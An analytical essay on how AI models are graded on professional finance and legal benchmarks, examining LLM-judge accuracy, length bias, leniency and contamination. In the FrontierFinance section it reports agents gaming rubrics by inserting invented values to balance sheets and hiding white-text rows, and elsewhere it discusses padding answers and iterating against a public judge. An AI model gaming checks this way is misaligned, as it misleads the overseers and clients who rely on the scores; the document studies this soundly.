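An average can also hide poor results on the criteria that are hardest to judge. On a set of difficult criteria in *RubricEval (2026)*, a test of LLM judges on instruction-following tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of only about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These criteria differ from PRBench's, but even strong models evidently can't judge every difficult criterion correctly.

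A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess the same answer five times on each criterion. During training, verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria on HealthBench and for a smaller but still large share on PRBench. Making the judge always choose its most likely next word produced more consistent verdicts, but agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when the judge reasoned at length.

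### Penalties and long answers

A model without access to the rubric can still try to score points by including everything that might be relevant. Negative criteria discourage this only if the rubric's author foresaw the particular mistake. Suppose an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a +7 criterion and a 5% chance of triggering a −7 one. On average, it adds 0.3 × 7 − 0.05 × 7 = 1.75 points. A sentence that no criterion covers doesn't change the score, even if it wastes the client's time.

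Some rubric categories reward guessing more than others. Scale AI reports that leading models did well at following instructions but poorly on "supplemental insight", meaning relevant information beyond what the user asked for. This category partly tests whether a model can guess which extra points one expert had in mind, and a longer answer has more chances to include them.

PRBench's own data is weak evidence that longer answers don't earn higher scores. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. The three wordiest models wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones but scored lower. However, these comparisons are between different models, and a strong model can win with a short answer even if padding would have raised its score further.

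Sharma and colleagues analyzed each research agent's reports separately. Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for only 6 to 8% of the variation in scores. Longer reports may also deserve higher scores, since they often contain more of what the rubric requires. To separate useful detail from padding, researchers would have to change an answer's length without changing its content, or deliberately damage its content and see whether the score falls.

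### Scores a year later

In November 2025, GPT-5 Pro had the best scores on both hard subsets, 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. Scale AI's page still lists these as the current best, but that text hasn't changed since 2025, despite changes in the models since then. The only newer hard-subset result that seems directly comparable is for a weaker system. *PoTRE (2026)* combined several reasoning agents based on a DeepSeek model and raised the model's finance score from 0.31 to 0.35.

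Scale AI has updated its legal leaderboard, but those scores appear to cover all 500 legal tasks rather than only the hard subset. GPT-5 Pro scores 49.89 there, which matches its 0.50 on the full set, and an older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the same number. The best score has risen from about 50 to 61 in a year. Comparing the 61 with the 37 on the hard subset would make progress look twice as fast.

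| Model | Score on the full legal set |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.0 |
| o3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.1 |

The ranking is odd. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, yet it scores below the much older o3. Claude Fable 5.2 scores almost ten points below its predecessor, Fable 5.1, perhaps partly because it ran at a lower reasoning setting. A low setting doesn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's score, since it ran at a very high one.

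OpenAI's models have probably not become worse at law since o3. They may have become more concise, which would lose them points for coverage. Other developers may have trained their models on rubrics like these, or o4-mini may misjudge the newer models' answers. Publishing the length of each model's answers and having experts regrade a sample would help show which explanation is right.

The leaderboard's margins of error apparently cover only the variation between repeated runs. GPT-5's is 0.03 points, which is too small to include the effect of which 500 questions the experts happened to write. If individual answers' scores typically vary by 25 points, the choice of questions alone adds a margin of about 2.2 points in each direction. Differences of a point or two near the top are therefore weak evidence of which model would do better on new legal questions.

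Muse models hold three of the top four places. Their developer, Meta, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. There is no sign that Meta had special access, and any developer can download the public tasks. But the connection is a good reason to want results on questions no developer has seen.

### Public rubrics and the unseen held-out set

PRBench is already available in a form that developers could train on. The public files contain the questions, the weighted criteria and the experts' notes on what a good answer should say. EnvCommons, a third-party project, has packaged them with a grader that returns a reward, as reinforcement learning requires, although it describes the package as an evaluation tool. Each task carries a canary, a unique string that developers can use to filter it out of their training data, but this protects only against accidental training.

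Yin and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, have openly trained on PRBench. They divided the 1,100 tasks in half, trained small open models on one half with rubric scores as the reward, and tested them on the other. Their best model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 41.7% on the hard tasks in the test half. That is higher than GPT-5 Pro's results, but the comparison means little because they used a different judge and only half of the tasks. The main results also omit the model's score before training, so they don't show how much it gained.

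A model that searches the web could also game PRBench today by finding its rubrics. The rubrics were not yet public when Akyürek and colleagues tested models with web search, so those models could not have found them. In those tests, o3's score on the hard legal tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.30 to 0.26.

Scale AI kept some PRBench tasks private to detect contamination in future models. It does not seem to have published any results from them or said how many there are. It has disclosed more about the private tasks for other benchmarks. For example, it has a separate leaderboard for 276 SWE-bench Pro tasks based on startups' private code. To test whether models had memorised GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Scale AI wrote 1,000 new problems of matching difficulty and released only 50.

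The same approach would work for PRBench. Scale AI could compare each model's score on the public and private tasks, using models from before November 2025 to correct for any difference in difficulty. A newer model that did unusually well on the public tasks would be suspect. But the private set would have to be fairly large. With 200 private legal tasks and the same 25-point variation between answers, only a gap of more than about 4 points could be distinguished from chance.

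Such a test would catch a model that had memorised the public tasks, but could miss one that had learned what PRBench's rubrics tend to reward. The private tasks presumably follow the same writing rules, so a habit of listing three thresholds and five assumptions would earn points there too. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, models trained with the better method also scored higher on the unseen half of the tasks. They may have become better advisers or better at satisfying rubrics. Experts could tell which by judging the answers without seeing the rubric, whereas testing the models on more questions from the same source wouldn't settle it.

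## FrontierFinance and ProfBench: grading financial models and reports

PRBench's finance tasks require written advice, but analysts also spend much of their time building financial models. These are workbooks that project a company's results under stated assumptions and estimate the value of the company or a deal. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Kensho Technologies and its parent company S&P Global released in April 2026, grades such workbooks. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, grades written reports in finance and three other fields.

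### Why a correct total is not enough

Changing an assumption in a financial workbook, such as the interest rate, updates the figures that depend on it only if their cells contain formulas. An agent can instead calculate the answer elsewhere and paste in the numbers. The workbook then shows the right total but cannot be used to test other assumptions. A grader that only compares the final figure with a reference answer will not detect this.

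Averaging many checks can also hide a fatal fault. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbook that passed 96% of its checks although its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. An average would have given it 60 out of 100, the level of a professional pass. The paper's benchmark, GAUGE, caps the score of such a workbook at 40.

A reviewer must also be able to trace each figure to its source, because an invented revenue figure looks just like one from an annual report. *BankerToolBench* (2026), whose rubrics come from investment bankers, therefore has a category for transparency and auditability.

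The hardest part is that many of the numbers have no single right answer. Lu and colleagues took workbooks that different professionals had built for the same company and graded each using another as the answer key. In the median pairing, a third of the figures were close enough to count as correct. Share prices agreed within 10% in 24% of pairings, and discount rates, which reflect how risky the company is, within half a percentage point in 13%. A grader that treats one expert's workbook as the truth would fail most other experts' workbooks.

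### A buyout task and its rubric

FrontierFinance has 25 tasks, five for each of five common types of financial model. A former investment banker and an AI data expert wrote them, and finance professionals reviewed them. Human experts also completed ten of the tasks, which took them 18.3 hours on average.

One task concerns the buyout of the games company Electronic Arts at $210 a share, with about a third of the money borrowed. The agent must find the company's figures in its official filings, build the workbook on a single sheet, and write a slide presentation that recommends for or against the deal. The rubric gives points by level, as in this item, in paraphrase:

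| Points | Interest expense in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 30 | Comes from the debt schedule, with a working switch for the circular calculation |
| 15 | Comes from the debt schedule, but the switch is missing or broken |
| 5 | A typed-in number that ignores changes in the debt |
| 0 | Missing, wrong or not properly linked |

The calculation is circular because interest depends on the debt, the debt depends on the cash left to repay it, and the cash depends on the interest. Krumdick and colleagues set the levels by how much work it would take a person to fix the fault. They count up to 140 criteria per rubric, but that figure apparently includes every level. The buyout rubric has 37 items with about 140 levels, worth 940 points in total.

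The rubric mostly avoids the problem of expert disagreement. The revenue forecast, for example, earns full marks for a detailed build-up and a documented rationale, whatever growth rate the agent chooses. But the revenue and cost forecasts together are worth only 30 of the 940 points, while the presentation is worth 180. The rubric therefore gives little weight to forecasting, the judgement that most affects what a buyer should pay.

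A gate works like a blocker. In the buyout rubric, using the wrong filing or fiscal period means an automatic zero, and the general rules also exclude workbooks that contain only fixed values. However, the lowest score in the table of expert grades is 35.3%, even though the table marks gate failures in red, so the averages apparently include points that failed workbooks earned elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8%, yet the graders thought six of its ten workbooks would take longer to revise than to rebuild.

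The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the rubric one category at a time. It has one tool that reads and analyses Excel files and another that looks up company filings, so it can check both the formulas and the sources. Krumdick and colleagues switched off its ability to operate a desktop, so it reads the file's contents but doesn't see the sheet on a screen as a client would.

### What the rubric added to the judge

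To test the rubric, Krumdick and colleagues had the judge grade workbooks with and without it, and compared both sets of scores with expert grades. With the rubric, the correlation rose from 0.204 to 0.627. Human graders' scores had a 0.965 correlation with the lead expert's.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* can be converted into the chance that a grader puts two randomly chosen workbooks in the same order as the expert:

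chance of the same order = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

| Grader | Correlation with experts | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without the rubric | 0.204 | 57% |
| LLM judge with the rubric | 0.627 | 72% |
| Human grader | 0.965 | 92% |

Random guessing would get 50%, so the judge was nearly useless without the rubric. Even with it, the judge reversed more than a quarter of pairs. Averages over 25 tasks are more reliable than single comparisons, unless the judge's errors consistently favour one agent. The judge gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.5%, about 20 points below the other three agents, and that gap is probably real. The scores for Sonnet 4.6 (84.0%) and Opus 4.6 (83.0%) are too close to rank the two agents.

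The test probably overstates what the rubric itself contributed. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for the judge that had no rubric. The prompt asked for one overall score from 0 to 100 and listed four general things to consider. The comparison therefore changed expert knowledge, the level of detail, and grading by category all at once. A short prompt written by a banker might have closed part of the gap.

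The sample was also small, since people graded only 20 workbooks produced by agents. If the correlation covers those 20, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.84. The human figure may be somewhat inflated, because a finance analyst guided the graders and verified their scorecards.

Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, since adding 20 points to every score would leave it unchanged. This judge was lenient, giving GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 83.0% on all 25 tasks, while experts gave them 70.9% and 61.8% on ten. Expert graders gave human professionals 77.2%. Comparing the judge's scores with that figure would suggest that both agents beat the professionals, but the experts scored both agents below them.

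### ProfBench's finance reports

ProfBench tasks require text answers, which avoids the difficulty of reading workbooks. There are 80 tasks, 20 each in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. The finance experts generally had at least two years' experience at a large bank. Each expert spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, without help from language models, and wrote both the question and its 15 to 59 criteria.

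One finance task is about a fund that sells bonds to pay for vaccination campaigns. The user wants an investment memo that explains how the fund raised its money, what could go wrong, and whether other causes could copy it. One criterion requires the memo to mention that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating, which takes knowledge of the fund. Another only requires it to describe vaccines as one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments, which almost any model could write without reading the documents.

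The agent receives the relevant documents along with the question. The judge receives only the answer and one criterion, and replies yes or no. It can therefore check the answer against a figure stated in the criterion, but not whether the rest of the answer is faithful to the sources. Each criterion is worth one to four points and none deducts points, so an invented figure that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score.

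Experts agreed much more closely on ProfBench than on PRBench, with a kappa of 0.912 against 0.589. ProfBench's more specific criteria may explain some of the difference. The judge that NVIDIA chose for ProfBench reached a macro F1 of 0.787 against the experts overall, and 0.722 in finance. Because the experts agreed so closely, disagreement among them can't explain much of the judge's error.

### Measuring whether a judge plays favourites

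A judge may favour models from its own family because their phrasing is easier for it to process or because it has learned the same errors. Krumdick and colleagues saw signs of this when Sonnet 4.6 graded its own workbooks, and they left its scores out of one analysis. Experts did not grade those workbooks, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem more carefully. Experts had marked whether answers by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1 met each criterion. For each model, the researchers subtracted the share of criteria the experts marked as met from the share the judge marked as met. The bias index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. A judge that is equally lenient to all three models scores zero, as it should, because equal leniency does not change their ranking.

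| Judge | Leniency to o3 | To Grok 4 | To R1 | Bias index | Macro F1 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +4.6 | 0.9 | 76.3 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −0.7 | −2.1 | 13.8 | 67.9 | $0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | 1.0 | 79.2 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | +1.6 | +0.3 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 78.4 | $0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 77.3 | $0.50 |
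| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 78.7 | $0.70 |

The judges did not consistently favor their own answers or those of models from the same company. GPT-4.1 nano graded o3, which is from its own company, much more harshly than it graded competitors' models. Of the three models that judged their own answers, only o3 was more lenient to itself than to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is unrelated to all three, was also most lenient to o3. The index is still useful because it detects unequal treatment whatever the cause.

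More reasoning generally improved agreement with the experts but also increased the bias. Wang and colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style, and at low effort for everything else. They rank judges by macro F1 minus the bias index, by which this mixed version tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 78.2.

That result is probably a little too good. The researchers compared about 60 judge settings on the same answers and created the mixed version after seeing where each effort level did well, so luck may have helped the winner, as it did with the many versions of Llama 4. The index also weights every criterion equally, while the benchmark's scores do not. With the benchmark's weights applied, experts put o3 0.9 points ahead of Grok 4 (52.7 to 51.8), and the judge put it 3.0 points ahead (53.5 to 50.5). The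 spread in leniency across the three models becomes 2.1 points, about four times the published index. That is still small, but it could decide a close ranking. A low index for o3 also doesn't guarantee that the judge will treat later OpenAI models fairly.

GAUGE limits the problem by relying less on an AI judge. It uses code for 54% of its scored checks and for all decisions about capping a score. When Lu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for the remaining checks, the ranking of agents hardly changed.

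### Cutting the cost of grading

Experts took more than two and a half hours on average to grade a FrontierFinance task. ProfBench's judge costs $0.70 for roughly 3,500 verdicts, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. Wang and colleagues compare this with $1,320 for a similar test of judges on PaperBench, a benchmark about reproducing AI research. The saving comes from a cheap model and short requests. Each request contains only a report and one criterion, so the average length is about 1,700 tokens (word fragments). A judge that has to open a workbook and look up filings would cost much more.

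Most of the cost comes from producing the reports. Having o3 write 16 reports for each of 40 tasks costs about $48, and judging them adds about $3.50. Wang and colleagues cut the $48 to $12 by averaging four reports per task, with more for tasks where scores vary most. Extra runs are much more useful on one chemistry task, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored anywhere from 11.2 to 63.8, than on another, where it scored between 82.0 and 96.1.

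They choose the number of runs *n* for each task to minimise the sum of *v* ÷ *n*, where *v* is the variance of that task's scores. Suppose two tasks have standard deviations of 16 and 4 points, so their variances are 256 and 16, and there is money for ten runs. Five runs of each task give a sum of 256/5 + 16/5 = 54.4. Eight runs of the first and two of the second give 256/8 + 16/2 = 40, which makes the combined score more precise at the same cost.

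In the paper, running each task an average of four times halved the random spread compared with a single run. Running every task exactly four times would also halve it, so most of the gain seems to come from repetition rather than from how the runs were allocated. Neither method reduces the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

### What a developer could exploit

FrontierFinance gives agents the rubric along with the task. This is defensible because clients also state what they want and the human experts had the rubric too. But it can encourage agents to satisfy a criterion's wording instead of its purpose. Krumdick and colleagues found that agents often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, invented values. One agent built about 88 hidden rows, with labels in white text, to imitate a table that Excel can produce with a single built-in function.

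The paper prints the whole buyout rubric and names the judge, Sonnet 4.6, which anyone can pay to use. An agent could submit drafts to it and revise them until the score stopped rising. Because the judge is lenient, some faults would never need fixing. Each rubric is written for a type of financial model rather than one company, so a developer could also train on other companies' buyouts without seeing any test tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) draws on 129 criteria shared across all its tasks. This lets its makers test the judge on each criterion separately, but it also gives developers a fixed list to train for.

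ProfBench is even easier to train against. Half of its tasks are public with their criteria, as are the judge and its one-sentence instruction. Each verdict costs a fiftieth of a cent, so a developer could use the judge to supply millions of training rewards. The other half is private but, as with PRBench, that protects only against memorised answers. Writing more gains little. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to be more verbose, its reports grew by 32% and its score rose by 1.1 points.

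GAUGE's ranges of acceptable values have a similar weakness, because an agent can learn which discount rates are typical without learning how to derive one. After Lu and colleagues trained agents on examples from a separate set of companies, the agents' valuation scores improved, but the agents were still better at building workbooks than at financial judgement.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, protects its tasks better. Its *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) has 103 tasks, of which one is public, 51 are available to companies under licence, and 51 are private. All the published scores come from the private tasks. Agents do each task both with a template and from scratch. For the template version, a program compares the cells with an expert's workbook, so judge bias cannot affect the score. For the version from scratch, GPT-5.4 Mini applies a rubric after Excel has recalculated the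 formulas. Claude Fable 5.1, the leader in October 2026, passed 89% of the rubric's formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones, a difference that a single total would hide. For questions about company filings, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) uses three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. The licensed tasks are the weak point. According to Vals AI's *Methodology*, the company gives customers statistical evidence that results on its licensed sets correlate with results on the private ones, which makes the licensed tasks as useful for practising as for honest testing.

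## Legal drafting and GDPval: rubrics against side-by-side comparison

The finance benchmarks in the previous section rely mainly on rubrics. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, instead relies on side-by-side comparison, as Chatbot Arena does. Education researchers call this method comparative judgement. In 2026, researchers had practising lawyers try both rubrics and side-by-side comparison on the same legal drafting tasks.

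### The case for each method

A rubric's main merit is that people can check and dispute the result. If a legal answer loses ten points for not citing a certain ruling, the system's developer can look for the citation or argue that the ruling doesn't apply. A side-by-side verdict that only says "Answer B was better" gives the developer nothing to dispute. Nagl points out that German law similarly requires examiners to give candidates the essential reasons for a grade, and bars them from marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong because it differs from the model solution.

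An experienced lawyer can tell a persuasive brief from a flat one, but would struggle to turn the difference into yes-or-no criteria. Side-by-side comparison can still reward the better brief, and it may also be easier for the grader. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1927 observation by L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of psychological measurement, that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving each a value on its own.

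### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks, 16 on business deals and 14 on litigation, from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. A task might be to revise an indemnity clause in the client's favour, draw up a checklist for closing a share purchase, or answer the arguments in an opponent's brief. Lawyers had written a rubric for each task and other lawyers had reviewed it. The rubrics give points for substance, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

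To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed answers whose quality ranking came from neither method. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by varying its instructions on six qualities, including depth, precision, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer so that one unusually good draft could not decide the result.

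The graders were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from task to task, so the group applied both methods to the same 30 tasks, but no lawyer used both on one task.

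| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order and −1 when it reverses them. Pooled comparisons nearly always produced the intended order, but pooled rubric scores were almost unrelated to it. The two methods' rankings therefore agreed weakly at best.

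The correlations make the difference look larger than it was for any one lawyer. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If every lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, a majority will pick it only about 64% of the time. Pooling the verdicts turned a modest advantage into a near-perfect ranking. A benchmark that collects one verdict per pair would not get this benefit.

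It is harder to say which method was more consistent, because almost no two lawyers compared exactly the same pair of answers. Lawyers who scored the same answers with the rubric agreed moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect). When two lawyers compared different versions from the same two levels side by side, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, barely more than chance.

The rubrics did badly mainly because answers from different levels earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria. Excellent answers scored higher than good ones in 13.3% of all cases and lower in 11.1%. Better rubrics might have done more, since nobody had checked these against graded answers.

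### When the weaker answer is longer

In 99.3% of the original pairs, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A grader who ignored the law and always chose the longer answer would have been right almost every time.

Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the intermediate answer in 300 of the old pairs to be longer than the excellent one, then brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000. The lawyers favoured the excellent answer in 43.7% of judgements, down from 70.3%.

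A simple model separates the effect of being longer (*L*) from everything else that favoured the excellent answer (*Q*):

before: 50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

after: 50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

The solution is *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original lead was associated with length. At equal lengths, they would have won about 57% of the time (margin of error 51% to 63%). That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the rubric figure may also include a length effect and covers a different mix of pairs.

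This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal answer may deserve to win because it deals with more exceptions, and the rewriting may have added useful analysis to the weaker answers. But the rubrics' poor result counts against them only if the excellent answers were really better, since answers that are mostly just longer should get little extra credit.

There is little independent evidence that the answers at higher levels were better. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience approved the method used to produce them. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-5.4 also preferred the answer from the higher of two neighbouring levels 67 to 69% of the time, but it may itself have favoured longer answers.

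When GPT-5.4 graded with a rubric, deductions cancelled the benefit of length. Longer answers met more criteria but also gave the judge more to penalise. From intermediate to excellent, the average number of points awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deduction rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the totals for the three levels were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

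All eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges recovered the intended order better by comparing answers side by side than by using the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gap, at 89.0% with comparison and 46.5% with the rubric. High scores on this test are weak evidence of legal judgement, because always choosing the longer answer would have scored 99.3%. The lawyers' comparisons also depended partly on appearance. A formula that used only features such as word count, readability and the number of headings and list items predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It predicted the choices of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, with an accuracy of 0.75.

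Yang and colleagues conclude that comparison is promising for ranking legal work and that rubrics remain useful for finding out what is wrong with an answer. They suggest combining the two, for example by giving graders a rubric to consult while they compare. That conclusion is reasonable, but the claim that comparison recovers quality "substantially better" needs to be tested by repeating the whole experiment with answers of equal length.

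### GDPval's blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies comparison to a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. The model has to produce finished files, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

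For those 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the work and explained their rankings. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. Work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, was rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

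The grading was not completely blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so graders who regularly used the models might have recognised the em dashes in OpenAI's outputs or the frequent first person in Claude's. Grok's outputs sometimes included the name "Grok".

Because expert grading is so expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It measured agreement by giving each verdict a value: 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one piece of work is

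1 − |first grader's value − second grader's value|

Two opposite verdicts therefore count as 0, and a tie against a win counts as 0.5. The automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts, who averaged 70.8% with one another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the grader beat guessing by 15.7 points and the experts beat it by 20.8. The grader's margin over guessing was about three-quarters of the experts', although OpenAI describes the gap between them as only five points.

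The grader agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models prefer their own answers. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. It had no internet access, could run only Python code, and struggled with sounds other than speech.

OpenAI offered the grader as a cheaper, experimental stand-in for experts, but said that it was not a full substitute and continued to recommend human comparison.

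### Scoring GDPval without people

In 2026 the best-known scores on these tasks come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rather than OpenAI, and involve no human graders. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on the 220 public tasks by comparing their work in pairs. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge sees two anonymous submissions in random order. A Bradley-Terry model, like the one behind Chatbot Arena, then turns the verdicts into ratings.

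An early version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The current version uses one of three models, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for each verdict. This limits favouritism but not preferences that all three judges share, such as for long or attractive documents.

OpenAI's figure of 47.6% came from comparing a model with professionals. GDPval-AA rates models only against each other, so its top model could be worse than most professionals or better than nearly all of them.

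### Rubrics and agreement with human graders

Nagl's survey of legal grading, from October 2026, seems at first to contradict the lawyers' experiment. It concludes that the most effective way to make an LLM judge agree with human graders is to give it a rubric written for the task. In one study of German law exams, researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences in grades more heavily than small ones. Giving GPT-5 the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its kappa from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. On four American law-school finals, the correlation with the professor's grades was 0.66 to 0.80 without the rubric and 0.78 to 0.93 with it. When the model had the rubric, comparing answers with each other worked no better than scoring them one at a time.

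The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The exam studies tested whether a model gives the grade an examiner would give, and an examiner's scheme helps with that. Yang and colleagues tested whether graders could recover an order built into the answers. A rubric can help with the first task but fail at the second if it doesn't cover whatever separates the answers. Nagl also warns that the benefit isn't universal, since the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the German graders.

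Nagl regards comparison as the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking, but considers it better suited to leaderboards than to exams. For rubric judges, the survey proposes seven safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A rubric for the task | An expert writes or reviews the criteria, which credit good arguments and sound alternative solutions |
| Quoted evidence | The judge quotes the passage that earns each credit, and a program checks that the passage exists |
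| Probes | Before use, the judge must give a blank answer almost nothing and must not reward padding or hidden instructions |
| Repeated runs | Researchers measure how much scores vary with the run, the judge and the rubric |
| Calibration | Researchers compare the judge with people who graded independently and blind |
| Escalation | The judge refers contradictory, unexpected or borderline answers to the examiner, who makes every final decision |
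| Records | The system logs the rubric version, the prompts, the quotations and every human correction |

The probes deal with gaming most directly. The quotation check is useful, but it proves only that a sentence is in the answer, not that the sentence makes the required point. For example, a lawyer may state a rule in order to reject it. Escalation would be costly for a benchmark with thousands of answers. Each safeguard has some support from law or other fields, but nobody has tested them all together.

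### Two checks on legal rubric judges

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, gives one indication of how well rubric judges work in law. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 questions from legal consultations and exams. Three experts then scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.36% of criteria. Its kappa of 0.589 was almost the same as that of PRBench's judge.

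The overall ranking was more reliable than the individual verdicts. On average, Qwen and an expert ordered 90% of model pairs the same way. Three other LLM judges agreed with Qwen on about 99% of pairs, though that comparison covered 18 models of very different strength, which are easier to rank than the six in the expert comparison. The result still suggests that LLM judges agree with one another more than with lawyers, and that a second judge is therefore a weak check on the first.

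The way LexRubric was built may also explain why its rubrics separated models while BigLaw Bench's barely separated answers. Chen and colleagues tried every rubric on a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. They looked for defects in the rubric if the larger models did not score higher, and dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This process removes vague criteria, but it may also remove questions on which the larger model's answer was no better.

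The German benchmark *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test. Three human reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions without knowing who wrote it. People working alone wrote 15 of the solutions, people using AI wrote 15, and models wrote 15. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used a reference solution and ten general criteria instead of a rubric for each case. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa for pass/fail decisions was 0.60. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100, so the judge's errors were within the range of human disagreement.

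Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. For each of five reviewers, they checked whether the judge matched the other reviewers' grades about as well as that reviewer did. On solutions that people had written, alone or with AI, the judge passed for three of the five. On solutions by models, it passed for none, and all six judges they tried did worse on these than on the human-written ones. With only 15 solutions by models, the test had little statistical power to show that a judge could replace a reviewer. The result is still a concern for benchmarks, because nearly all the answers they grade come from models.

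Neither check is fully independent of the survey's argument. Nagl led both the survey and BenGER, and Chen and colleagues tested their own rubrics.

### Which method is easier to game

A developer who cannot see the criteria will probably find side-by-side comparison easier to game than a rubric. It can make every answer longer and better looking without knowing the task, and the length experiment suggests that even practising lawyers favour longer answers. On GDPval, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a general prompt that told it to check its work, convert each page to an image and look for layout faults. The prompt removed black squares that had spoiled more than half of GPT-5's PDF files, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. This was a real improvement, because a client would welcome cleaner files, but it did not require better legal or financial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 led the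 original ranking and was particularly strong on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

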